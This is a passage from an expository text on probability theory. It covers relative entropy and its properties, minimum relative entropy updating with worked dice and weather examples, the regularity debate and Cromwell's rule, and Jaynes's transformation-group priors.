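- **Sign.** Caticha defines relative entropy as $-D(p\|q)$ and maximises it. The entry *Kullback Leibler information* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics also gives the name "relative entropy" to the negative quantity.
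- **Order.** Shore writes $H(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})$, with $\mathbf{p}$ as the initial estimate and $\mathbf{q}$ as the final one, so the letters have the opposite roles from those used here.
- **Divergence.** Kullback and Leibler used this word for the sum $D(p\|q) + D(q\|p)$, which Harold Jeffreys had already used in 1948. Most writers now use it for one of the two terms.
- **Cross-entropy.** This now usually means $-\sum p_i \ln q_i$, which equals $D(p\|q) + H(p)$. Minimising it over $p$ rewards low entropy. For the player whose expected score has risen to 2, it would give probability 1/2 to a score of 1, 1/2 to a score of 3, and nothing to a score of 2.

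### Three properties

*Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.* The proof uses the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Summing over the outcomes with positive $p_i$,

$$-D(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - 1 \;\le\; 0 .$$

This is Gibbs' inequality in another form. Under the principle, someone whose prior already satisfies the new constraint should therefore keep that prior, since doing so gives a relative entropy of zero, the smallest possible value.

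Relative entropy does not depend on the choice of variable because, as in Jaynes's limit, the ratio $p/q$ is the same in every variable. For example, if $p$ is uniform in the side of the cube and $q$ is uniform in its volume, the relative entropy is 0.901 whether we use the side or the volume as the variable.

*The relative entropy of a whole distribution splits into a part between groups of outcomes and a part within them.* This is the *chain rule*. Divide the outcomes into cells, and write $P_c$ and $Q_c$ for the total probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to cell $c$. Each $p_i$ is $P_c$ times the probability of $i$ within its cell, and the same goes for $q_i$, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of two logarithms. Averaging gives

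$$D(p\|q) = \sum_c P_c \ln\frac{P_c}{Q_c} + \sum_c P_c\, D(p_{\cdot|c}\|q_{\cdot|c}) ,$$

where $p_{\cdot|c}$ is the distribution within cell $c$.

If the prior is the earlier weather probabilities of 1/2 for dry, 1/3 for rain and 1/6 for snow, and the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the relative entropy is 0.206. Of this, 0.193 comes from the probability of wet weather rising from 0.5 to 0.8. The remaining 0.013 comes from rain becoming three times as probable as snow instead of twice.

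The chain rule shows how to update when new information concerns only the probabilities of the cells. If a trusted forecast puts the probability of wet weather at 0.8, the first sum must be 0.193. The second sum reaches its minimum of zero when the proportions within each cell stay the same. Rain therefore gets probability 0.533 and snow 0.267, still two to one. This is Jeffrey's rule, and Bayes's rule is the special case in which one cell gets probability 1. Maximum entropy would give rain and snow 0.4 each, because it does not use the prior belief that rain is likelier.

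Additivity, which Shore states as a separate property, follows from the chain rule. If two quantities are independent under both $p$ and $q$, the relative entropy of the pair is the sum of their individual relative entropies.

### The general solution

The calculation follows the one for maximum entropy. We want the least $D(p\|q)$ among distributions for which $\sum_i p_i f_k(x_i) = F_k$ for each of $m$ quantities. With the same multipliers as before, setting the derivative for $p_i$ to zero gives $\ln(p_i/q_i) + \lambda_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x_i) = 0$, and so

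$$p_i = \frac{q_i}{Z}\exp\Big\{-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x_i)\Big\}, \qquad Z = \sum_i q_i \exp\Big\{-\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x_i)\Big\}.$$

The only difference from the earlier solution is the factor $q_i$. The relation $-\partial \ln Z/\partial\lambda_k = F_k$ still determines the multipliers. The relative entropy of the solution is $-\ln Z - \sum_k \lambda_k F_k$.

To check that this is a minimum, let $r$ be any other distribution that meets the constraints. The logarithm of $p_i/q_i$ is $-\ln Z - \sum_k\lambda_k f_k(x_i)$, and its average is the same under $r$ as under $p$, because both give the quantities $f_k$ the same expected values. Hence

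$$D(r\|q) = D(r\|p) + D(p\|q).$$

Since $D(r\|p)$ is positive unless $r$ and $p$ are the same, every other candidate $r$ is further from $q$ than $p$ is, so the solution is unique. The equation resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with relative entropies in place of squared lengths.

Shore reads the same equation as a statement about accuracy. If $r$ is the correct distribution, moving from $q$ to $p$ brings the player closer to it by exactly $D(p\|q)$. This holds whatever the correct distribution is, as long as it meets the constraints. It is not guaranteed if the news about the expected score is false.

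The equation also shows when one can learn in stages. Among distributions that meet the first constraint, $D(r\|q)$ and $D(r\|p)$ differ by a fixed amount, so both rank the candidates in the same order. Someone who has already updated on the die's average of 4.5 can therefore start from the updated distribution when they learn that half of the throws were even. If they impose both constraints, they get the same answer as if they had learned both facts together. If they impose only the new constraint, the expected score falls from 4.5 to 4.41, so the old constraint no longer holds.

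### The player's new probabilities

In the player's problem, the solution multiplies the prior probabilities by $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$, where $r = e^{-\lambda}$. An expected score of 2 requires scores of 1 and 3 to be equally probable, so $0.5r = 0.2r^3$. This gives $r = \sqrt{2.5} = 1.581$. The three products are 0.791, 0.750 and 0.791, and dividing by their sum gives

$$p = (0.339,\ 0.322,\ 0.339).$$

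This is close to the uniform distribution, but its relative entropy from the prior is slightly lower, at 0.0699 compared with 0.0702.

The difference comes from the player's background knowledge. The ratio $p_1p_3/p_2^2$ compares the probabilities of the outer scores with that of the middle score. In the prior it is $0.5 \times 0.2/0.3^2 = 1.11$. The solution multiplies it by $r \cdot r^3/(r^2)^2 = 1$, so it stays at 1.11. Learning the expected score gives no reason to change this ratio, because moving equal amounts of probability from the middle score to its two neighbours leaves the expected score the same. Maximum entropy sets the ratio to 1, whatever the player believed.

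Stronger prior opinions make a bigger difference. Suppose the player had started from (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), perhaps because the game seldom ends in a 2. The expected score would have been 1.9, and the news would have led to (0.450, 0.101, 0.450). A 2 would still be rare, whereas maximum entropy would have raised its probability to 1/3.

### The two directions

Relative entropy is not a true distance, because $D(p\|q)$ and $D(q\|p)$ generally differ. Minimising $D(q\|p)$ over $p$ also keeps $p$ close to the prior $q$, but it generally gives a different answer.

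For the player, minimising $D(q\|p)$ means maximising $\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$. Scores of 1 and 3 must have the same probability, $a$, so the quantity to maximise is $0.7\ln a + 0.3\ln(1-2a)$. Its derivative is zero when $0.7/a = 0.6/(1-2a)$, which gives $a = 0.35$ and the distribution (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). The general solution is

$$p_i = \frac{q_i}{1 + \sum_k \mu_k\,(f_k(x_i) - F_k)},$$

where the $\mu_k$ are a new set of multipliers. An outcome whose score equals the required expected value keeps its prior probability exactly, which is why a score of 2 still has 0.30.

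| Distribution with expected score 2 | $D(p\Vert q)$ | $D(q\Vert p)$ | $p_1p_3/p_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.339, 0.322, 0.339) | 0.0699 | 0.0675 | 1.11 |
| (0.350, 0.300, 0.350) | 0.0710 | 0.0664 | 1.36 |
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.0702 | 0.0690 | 1.00 |
| (0.250, 0.500, 0.250) | 0.1379 | 0.1487 | 0.25 |

The direction matters even when the reference distribution is uniform. *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods* (Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues, 2017) points out that one direction then gives maximum entropy, while the other maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. For the die with an average of 4.5, the second method gives a six a probability of 0.392 and a one 0.071, compared with 0.347 and 0.054 under maximum entropy.

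Both directions of relative entropy give the same update when the new information is about the probabilities of cells. The chain rule holds for both, and minimising either one leaves the proportions within each cell unchanged, so both would give rain 0.533 and snow 0.267 after the forecast. Their results differ only under other kinds of constraint, such as constraints on expected values.

$D(p\|q)$ averages with the probabilities the player is adopting, whereas $D(q\|p)$ averages with those the player is giving up. Minimising $D(q\|p)$ makes sense when $q$ records observed frequencies and $p$ is a hypothesis about them. Suppose that ten games produced five 1s, three 2s and two 3s, and that we know the expected score is 2. The probability of that sequence of results is $a^5(1-2a)^3a^2$, which is greatest at $a = 0.35$. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and minimising $D(q\|p)$ is the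 same calculation.

The player's prior consists of beliefs that the news has shown to need revision, so it is not a record of this kind. Averaging with the new probabilities is therefore more natural, but this does not prove that the player should do so.

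## Why outcomes that the data leave open keep some probability

In 1957 Jaynes observed that the maximum-entropy distribution gives positive weight to every situation that the information does not absolutely exclude. For the die with an average of 4.5, even a one gets a probability of 0.054.

The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská, who studied common-sense rules for uncertain reasoning, call this property *open-mindedness*. Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*, states it formally as the requirement that the chosen distribution give an outcome positive probability if at least one permitted distribution does. The information therefore excludes an outcome only if every permitted distribution gives it zero probability.

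### The trouble with a zero

Suppose the reported average of the die is 5, and someone therefore gives a one probability 0. That amounts to claiming that the next throw will not be a one, which the report does not support. For example, the ten throws 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 include a one and average exactly 5.

An average of 5 on a die does not establish that a one has probability zero, but it does not establish that a one has probability 0.02 either. Any exact probability goes beyond the reported average. Zero is worse than other unsupported values because later evidence cannot correct it. Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence. If a hypothesis starts at one in a million, and the evidence is a billion times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, its probability rises to 0.999. A hypothesis that starts at zero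 stays there, because zero times any finite factor is zero.

A forecaster who gives an outcome probability 0 also risks an infinite penalty under the *logarithmic score*. The penalty is the surprise of the outcome that occurs, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave it. One infinite penalty outweighs any number of good forecasts. For a die with an average of 5, maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.059 to throwing a one or a two. If that figure is right, ten throws have a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

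The infinite penalty depends on the choice of score, however. The quadratic score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual outcome, 0 for the rest). It never exceeds 2, so giving zero probability to the outcome that occurs is penalised only finitely. Defending entropy with the logarithmic score therefore assumes part of what the defence is meant to prove.

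### Why the optimum has no unforced zeros

An outcome with a small probability $\varepsilon$ adds $-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon$ to the entropy. This is 6.9 times $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, and 13.8 times $\varepsilon$ when it is one in a million. Taking that probability from outcomes that already have positive probability changes their contributions by a roughly fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the total entropy therefore rises.

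The general proof uses relative entropy, and maximum entropy is the case in which the reference distribution $q$ is uniform. Let $p$ be the permitted distribution with the least relative entropy from $q$. Suppose that $p$ gives outcome $j$ probability zero, although some other permitted distribution $r$ gives it positive probability and has finite relative entropy from $q$. Now mix a little of $r$ into $p$:

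$$p^{(t)} = (1-t)\,p + t\,r , \qquad 0 < t < 1 .$$

The mixture is permitted as well, because the constraints fix expected values. As $t$ increases, its relative entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,D\big(p^{(t)}\|q\big) = \sum_i (r_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{p^{(t)}_i}{q_i} ,$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes that $p$ or $r$ allows. Consider what happens to each term as $t$ shrinks towards zero. For every outcome with positive $p_i$, the term approaches a finite number. For outcome $j$, the term is $r_j \ln(t\,r_j/q_j)$, which falls without limit. Any other outcome that $r$ allows and $p$ does not behaves in the same way. The whole sum is therefore negative for small enough $t$, so a slight move from $p$ towards $r$ reduces the relative entropy. That contradicts the assumption that $p$ had the least, and so $p_j$ cannot be zero.

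Suppose a die has an expected score of 5. The distribution (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) satisfies this constraint and has an entropy of 1.280, but it rules out a one and a two. The distribution (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7) also satisfies it and allows both. Mixing a fraction $t = 0.01$ of the second distribution into the first gives each of those faces a probability of 0.001 and raises the entropy to 1.290. The gain in entropy divided by $t$ is 1.06 here, 1.98 for $t = 10^{-4}$ and 2.91 for $t = 10^{-6}$, and it keeps growing as $t$ shrinks.

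The proof assumes, as Landes does, that the set of permitted distributions is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. Without convexity, the property can fail. If the only permitted distributions over three outcomes were (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), maximum entropy would choose the first, which has an entropy of 0.693 against 0.639, and so give zero probability to an outcome that the second allows.

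When the constraints are on expected values, the argument is shorter, because the solution multiplies each $q_i$ by an exponential, which is never zero. But this assumes that finite multipliers exist, and in some cases they don't.

### Where zeros come from

If a die's expected score is 6, the only distribution that satisfies this constraint gives a six probability 1. The exponential formula could produce this distribution only if the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring faces were infinite. The zeros for the other faces are consistent with open-mindedness, because no distribution that satisfies the constraint gives those faces any probability.

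Outcomes known to be impossible should have zero probability. Jaynes described a case in which we know by logic, before seeing the data, that a quantity cannot exceed 6. A conventional statistical analysis that leaves out this fact could estimate the quantity at 8, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 9. A Bayesian prior that includes the limit is zero above 6, and so is every posterior derived from it.

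An expected score of 6 gives every other face zero probability, which is harder to defend when the 6 is the average of past throws. Suppose a die has shown a six in each of a thousand throws. Treating that average as a constraint makes a six certain on the next throw, although a run of sixes does not exclude a five. Someone who started with every possible bias of the die equally probable and applied Bayes's rule to the thousand throws would give a six a probability of 1001/1006, leaving about half a per cent for the other faces combined. The excessive confidence in this example comes from turning a past average into an equation about the next throw, a step that van Enk and others reject.

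Open-mindedness also sets no lower limit on the probabilities. With an expected score of 5.99, the maximum-entropy probability of a one is about one in ten billion. This is positive, so evidence could in principle raise it, but it is negligible for most practical purposes.

The other source of zeros is the prior. The solution multiplies each prior probability by a finite factor, so a prior probability of zero stays zero, as it does under Bayes's rule. Suppose the player of the game with scores 1, 2 and 3 was sure that nobody ever scores 3 and so held the prior (0.5, 0.5, 0). On hearing that the expected score is 2, this player must become certain that the score will be 2, because no other distribution over scores of 1 and 2 has that expected value. If the expected score were 2.1, every distribution with that expected value would have infinite relative entropy from the prior, and the principle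 would give no answer.

If the player instead starts by giving a score of 3 a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally between 1 and 2, learning that the expected score is 2 changes the probabilities to (0.041, 0.918, 0.041). The player still thinks a 2 very likely, but the probability of a 3 has risen about forty-fold, and further information can raise it again.

Whether a prior zero is permanent depends on the direction in which we measure relative entropy. Minimising $D(q\|p)$ instead of $D(p\|q)$ would take the player from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), because $D(q\|p)$ stays finite when $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $q$. The player could then recover from a mistaken zero, but news about an average could also give positive probability to outcomes that the player had properly ruled out, which Bayes's rule never does.

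If a constraint forces an outcome's probability to zero, that outcome has a prior probability of zero at the next update. Suppose someone accepts a report that a die's expected score is 6, and then hears that the true figure is 5.5. No distribution with finite relative entropy to their current beliefs satisfies the second report, so they have to go back and update from the beliefs they held before the first.

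### A rule that gives zero to open possibilities

Some reasonable-looking rules can assign zero probability to outcomes that the data leave open. One is minimising the sum of the squared probabilities, which Jaynes discussed in *Probability Theory* just before turning to Shannon's entropy. This is the rule that gave a one a probability of 0.024 for an average of 4.5.

With an expected score of 5, the probabilities would again rise in equal steps, of 0.086, if they were allowed to be negative, and a one would have probability −0.048. The best we can do is give a one probability 0 and solve again for the other five faces. The steps are then 0.1, and a two also gets exactly 0. The result is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The rule gives a one no probability whenever the expected score is 4.67 or more.

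*Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) gives the maximum-entropy probabilities for the same constraint. The table also includes the maximum log-probability method that Abbas and colleagues compare with maximum entropy.

| Rule, with an expected score of 5 | one | two | three | four | five | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sum of squares | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
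| Greatest entropy | 0.0205 | 0.0385 | 0.0723 | 0.1357 | 0.2548 | 0.4781 |
| Greatest sum of logarithms | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.570 |

Minimising the sum of squares can leave a face with zero probability because the square of a tiny probability is much smaller still. Raising a face's probability from 0 to 0.001 can reduce the sum only through the changes it forces in the other probabilities, and those changes may increase the sum instead. The one-per-cent mixture that raised the entropy from 1.280 to 1.290 also raises the sum of squares, from 0.30000 to 0.30022, so it is worse under this rule.

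This is a good reason to prefer entropy to the sum of squares, at least for someone who accepts the complaints about zeros, but it is not a reason to prefer entropy to every other rule. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the log-probability method never gives zero to an outcome that some permitted distribution allows. It gives a one more than twice the probability that maximum entropy does. Maximising the sum of the square roots of the probabilities also avoids zeros. In general, a rule that maximises a sum of separate terms, one for each probability, avoids zeros whenever the slope of those terms becomes infinite as the probability approaches zero. Infinitely many rules meet this condition, and they give different values for every number in the table.

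Landes lists six conditions from which Paris and Vencovská's theorem derives maximum entropy. Open-mindedness is not one of them, but Landes notes that the resulting rule is open-minded. This property is a desirable consequence of the principle, and some rival rules lack it, but the case for Shannon's formula has to rest on other arguments.

### Should every possibility have a positive probability?

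The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name *Cromwell's rule* for the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, except for statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving some probability, even if only one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. If you gave it none, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

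Philosophers debate a similar principle called *regularity*. Hájek, in *Staying Regular*, gives its general form as the claim that if something is possible, its probability is positive. Versions differ over what "possible" means. David Lewis applied the principle to the beliefs a rational person would hold before having any evidence, and allowed zero only for a proposition that is true in no possible world. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, discusses a version that is relative to a person, in which rational people give probability zero only to what they are already certain is false. This version is the closest to Jaynes's remark, since it allows someone who knows that a throw was even to give the odd faces zero.

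Lewis's main arguments are about learning. People should be able to learn anything that is possible, but Bayes's rule divides by the prior probability of what they learn, which makes no sense if that probability is zero. Also, anyone who initially gives a possible proposition probability zero will never believe it, whatever the evidence. Easwaran replies that both arguments rely on defining conditional probability as a ratio. The philosopher Karl Popper instead took conditional probabilities as basic, so they can exist even when the condition has probability zero. On this account, someone can come to believe a proposition of probability zero if the evidence also had probability zero. Easwaran adds that if nobody could ever obtain such evidence, never believing the proposition isn't stubborn.

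Easwaran's reply is convincing for the infinitely precise propositions he has in mind. It is a much weaker defence of someone who gives probability zero to rolling a one on a die, because a one can be observed. After seeing a one, this person needs beliefs about the next throw, and has to take them from a separate set of conditional probabilities that the zero does not determine. By preparing such a set, they in effect admit that a one might come up.

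The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a betting argument to defend giving every possible proposition some probability. If you give a proposition probability zero, you should regard zero dollars as a fair price at which to sell a bet that pays a dollar if it is true. But if the proposition is possible, the sale might lose you a dollar and can never gain you anything. Easwaran answers that a person's probabilities need only settle which bets are favourable at prices above or below the expected payoff. When the price equals the expected payoff, other facts can break the tie, including the fact that one side can lose and cannot win. The standard betting argument for the laws of probability still works if we accept this. It shows that people who break those laws will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, and we can adjust the prices by less in total than the sure loss so that every bet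 looks strictly favourable to them.

Easwaran suspects that the real motive for regularity is the simpler idea that zero ought to *mean* impossible. If a possible proposition and a contradiction both get zero, these probabilities represent a person as equally confident in both. Easwaran accepts that the person is not equally confident in them, but denies that these probabilities have to show the difference. A full description of someone's beliefs also includes the set of possibilities and the conditional probabilities, and either can show it.

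### The difficulty with infinite spaces

Regularity is easy to accept for finite outcome spaces but harder to accept for infinite ones. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed for ever. The probability that every toss lands heads is at most $1/2^n$ for every $n$, since the first $n$ tosses must all land heads. No positive real number is that small, yet all heads seems as possible as any other sequence. Easwaran's other example is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. For every $n$, the centre line lies inside a strip $1/n$ as wide as the board, so the probability of hitting the line exactly is also below every positive real number.

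When there are too many possible outcomes to arrange in a list, even an infinite one, some of them must have probability zero. The possible side lengths of a cube are an example. At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can have probabilities of at least 1/10, at most a hundred can have at least 1/100, and so on. Every outcome with positive probability appears in one of these finite groups, so we could list all such outcomes, and any outcome left off the list must have probability zero.

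Lewis and Skyrms proposed to save regularity with *infinitesimals*, numbers that are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had constructed a consistent system of them, the hyperreals, in the 1960s. Timothy Williamson offered a counterexample in 2007. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, let $x$ be the probability that all tosses land heads, and $y$ the probability that all tosses after the first do. The first toss is independent of the rest, so $x = y/2$. But the tosses after the first are also an endless series of fair tosses, so $y$ should equal $x$. Then $x = x/2$, which no positive infinitesimal satisfies, because half of it is a smaller infinitesimal. Only zero does.

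A defender of regularity has to deny that the two events must have the same probability. Howson argued in 2017 that the events differ in structure. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, answers that only the sets representing the events in a mathematical model differ in this way, whereas Williamson's claim was about the tosses themselves. Regularity also conflicts with symmetry outside coin tossing. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that regular probabilities can change when a set of possible outcomes is moved rigidly from one place to another, even if the set is simple and countable.

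*Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that no regular assignment exists on a large enough space, even with hyperreal values and much weaker laws of probability. Pruss's *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox* shows that the existence of anything like regular probabilities implies that one can cut up a ball and reassemble it into two balls of the same size. Easwaran objects that hyperreals draw many more distinctions than people's degrees of belief do. Infinitesimals therefore look like a poor way to defend a universal rule against giving possible outcomes zero probability. But Pruss's *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021) argues that the troublesome cases that do arise in science need only ordinary probabilities and a careful choice of distribution that keeps enough regularity.

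Jaynes would have rejected the examples as they stand. In *Probability Theory* he admitted only finite sets and infinite sets that arise as well-behaved limits of finite ones, and he blamed the paradoxes on starting directly with an infinite set. On this view one should begin with $n$ tosses. Maximum entropy then gives each sequence probability $1/2^n$, which is positive for every $n$ and becomes zero only in the limit.

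Jaynes's own method for continuous quantities has the same feature, since every exact value for the side of the cube has probability zero, whatever the information. But the solution multiplies the reference density by a positive factor, so any range of values with positive probability in the reference distribution keeps some. The method therefore meets a weaker condition than regularity, which is that an update should not reduce a positive probability to zero unless a constraint forces it to. The infinite examples do not violate this condition.

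### Possibilities that nobody listed

The principle can give positive probability only to outcomes included in the outcome space. If the outcome space for a die consists of its six faces, the die coming to rest on its edge against a book has probability zero, and nothing in the method shows that this outcome was left out.

If we add landing on an edge as a seventh outcome and have no other information, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/7, far higher than anyone who has thrown dice would expect. Minimum relative entropy can do better if the prior gives the edge a tiny probability, but the user has to choose that probability. A reported average of 5 doesn't help with this choice, because a die on its edge has no score.

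The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for what people have not yet imagined by keeping a *catch-all* hypothesis, which states that none of the seriously proposed hypotheses is true. The catch-all is hard to update by Bayes's rule, because the rule needs the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and a hypothesis with no definite content does not determine that probability.

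## Where the reference distribution comes from

Minimising relative entropy requires a reference distribution $q$. For a die that might come to rest on its edge, $q$ should make the edge improbable, but neither the entropy formula nor the reported average supplies such a distribution. What could justify a choice of $q$ depends on what $q$ represents.

### Earlier beliefs or complete ignorance

On one reading, $q$ is what somebody believed before the new information arrived. Kullback's 1959 rule can be read this way, as can P. M. Williams's account of belief revision and the axioms of John Shore and Rodney Johnson, both from 1980. The player who gave the three scores probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 may have had good reasons for them, but the rule uses only the numbers, so it does not explain where belief starts. If the player reached those numbers by updating earlier ones, the earlier ones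 need an origin too, and eventually we get back to somebody who had never seen the game.

Jaynes's function $m$ is meant to represent complete ignorance. This reading needs a theory of ignorance, and some critics deny that complete ignorance exists. Jaynes thought this objection as absurd as rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist. In his view, a theory of inference can no more avoid complete ignorance than arithmetic can avoid zero.

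A flat distribution over many quantities can imply a strong belief about their average. *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Brewer, 2026) considers a flat distribution over 100 unknown quantities, each between 0 and 100. Their average then has an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of only 2.9, so it almost certainly lies between 40 and 60. Someone who knows nothing about the average should not accept this distribution as it stands. Brewer keeps it as the prior and adds a constraint that specifies the probabilities of the different values of the average. This solves the problem, but the user has to supply those probabilities.

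### Six cases or fourteen

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld constructed an example in which the maximum-entropy answer depends on how finely one describes a die. Someone looking at a die on a table sees the top face and one or two side faces, and can note whether the spots on those side faces total less than, the same as or more than the score on top.

On a standard die, where opposite faces add up to seven, some combinations cannot occur. With a one on top, the total is always greater. With a four on top, the sides are one, two, five and six. No single side or neighbouring pair makes exactly four, so the total is either less or greater. With a six on top, all three results are possible. Altogether, 14 combinations are possible.

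Suppose that the only other information is an expected score of 55/14, or about 3.93. We can maximise entropy over the six faces, or over the 14 cases and then add up the cases for each face:

| Top face | one | two | three | four | five | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum entropy over six faces | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
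| Maximum entropy over 14 cases | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

With six outcomes, the required expected score of 55/14 makes each face about 1.16 times as probable as the one before it. With 14 outcomes, equal probabilities already give that expected score, because (1 + 4 + 9 + 8 + 15 + 18)/14 = 55/14, so the constraint changes nothing. Both calculations use the same report about the same die, but a four is likelier than a three in the first and less likely in the second.

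Laplace's rule has the same difficulty with the totals of two dice. To see how it gets into the entropy, write $P_c$ for the probability of face $c$ and $n_c$ for its number of cases. The constraint concerns only the faces, so the cases within a face are equally probable at the maximum and contribute an entropy of $\ln n_c$. The quantity that we maximise over 14 cases is therefore

$$H(P) + \sum_c P_c \ln n_c .$$

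The extra term increases as probability moves to faces with more cases. It gives a six a weight of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and a one a weight of zero, although the only difference is that there is more to notice when a six is on top.

### Why relative entropy avoids the conflict

Suppose that a fine description has outcomes grouped into cells, that its prior gives each cell $c$ a total probability $Q_c$, and that the new information restricts only the cell probabilities $P_c$. By the chain rule, the relative entropy is the sum of a part between the cells, $\sum_c P_c \ln(P_c/Q_c)$, and a part within them. Keeping the prior proportions within each cell makes the second part zero, whatever the values of $P_c$, so only the first part remains to be minimised. If the coarse description, whose outcomes are the cells themselves, has the same prior probabilities $Q_c$, then its relative entropy equals this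 first part, and minimising it gives the same $P_c$.

In the die example, one person gives each face a prior probability of 1/6. Another distinguishes the 14 cases but still gives each face a total of 1/6, for instance by giving each of the three cases of a six a probability of 1/18. After learning the expected score, both will give a six a probability of 0.234, and the second person will give each of its three cases 0.078.

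The proof also works for other priors. If someone starts with 1/14 for each case, the corresponding prior over faces already has an expected score of 55/14, so they will keep it. A six then gets 0.214 whether they list six faces or 14 cases. Relative entropy guarantees that the two descriptions agree, but the probabilities they give depend on the prior. For a real die the choice of prior is easy, because the number of side faces in view depends on where the viewer stands and has no effect on how the die lands. In an unfamiliar subject, people may not have such knowledge to guide their choice.

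### Problems that an ignorant person cannot tell apart

In 1968 Jaynes proposed a way to find the prior that represents complete ignorance. He required that people with the same information assign the same probabilities, so an ignorant person who cannot tell two problems apart must use the same prior in both. For example, if swapping the labels "two" and "five" on a die leaves the problem unchanged, those faces must have the same probability. A *transformation group* is a collection of changes, such as relabellings, shifts or changes of unit, each of which turns a problem into an equivalent one. The prior for complete ignorance is the one that none of these changes alters.

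Jaynes distinguished this method, which relies on indifference between problems, from Laplace's, which relies on indifference between events. Indifference between events is often a matter of intuition, but Jaynes thought a sufficiently careful statement of the problem would settle indifference between problems.

Take an unknown size $\sigma$, such as the typical error of an instrument. One person measures it in metres and has the density $f(\sigma)$. Another uses a different unit, in which the same size is $\sigma' = a\sigma$, and has the density $g(\sigma')$. If the two agree about the instrument, then $f(\sigma)\,d\sigma = g(\sigma')\,d\sigma'$, and so $f(\sigma) = a\,g(a\sigma)$. If both are also completely ignorant of the size, their problems look alike, so $f$ and $g$ must be the same function:

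$$f(\sigma) = a\,f(a\sigma) \quad \text{for every } a > 0 .$$

Setting $\sigma = 1$ gives $f(a) = f(1)/a$, so the density is proportional to $1/\sigma$. Under this prior, $\sigma$ is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, whatever the unit.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had already recommended $1/\sigma$ for positive quantities, because the rule keeps its form when one replaces $\sigma$ by a power of $\sigma$. Jaynes's derivation gives a different reason for the rule and applies only to positive quantities that set the scale of the problem.

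Jaynes imagined a large population whose members have read conflicting reports and hold different values of $\theta$, an unknown probability of success. Everyone then receives the same piece of evidence, which is $a$ times as probable if the next trial succeeds as if it fails. Bayes's rule multiplies each person's odds, $\theta/(1-\theta)$, by $a$. Jaynes defined total confusion as the state in which the evidence changes individuals' opinions but not the distribution of opinions in the population.

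The odds now behave as a size does under a change of unit, so their density must be proportional to $(1-\theta)/\theta$, which is one divided by the odds. To turn this into a density for $\theta$, we multiply by the derivative of the odds, $1/(1-\theta)^2$, and get

$$f(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)} .$$

Jaynes then treated the population as a single statistician who wants to estimate $\theta$. This step is less secure than the others, because a population whose members disagree differs from one person with no opinion.

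With Jaynes's prior, the probability of success on the next trial after $r$ successes in $n$ trials is $r/n$, the observed frequency, whereas Laplace's uniform prior gives $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Jaynes's example is a jar of an unknown chemical. If one sample dissolves in water, a chemist concludes that they all will, but Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next one will. Jaynes's prior puts nearly all its weight near 0 and 1, so it leads to the chemist's conclusion. Updating it on one success and one failure gives the uniform distribution, so Jaynes took Laplace's prior to describe someone who already knows that both results are possible.

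### Priors that do not add up to 1

Neither function is a probability distribution, because no constant factor can make its integral 1. The integral of $1/\sigma$ from $s$ to $t$ is $\ln(t/s)$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases or $s$ approaches zero. The integral of $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ is the logarithm of the odds, which diverges as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. Statisticians call such priors *improper*. They give the relative weight of two limited ranges, but $1/\sigma$ gives no probability that $\sigma$ is below 10.

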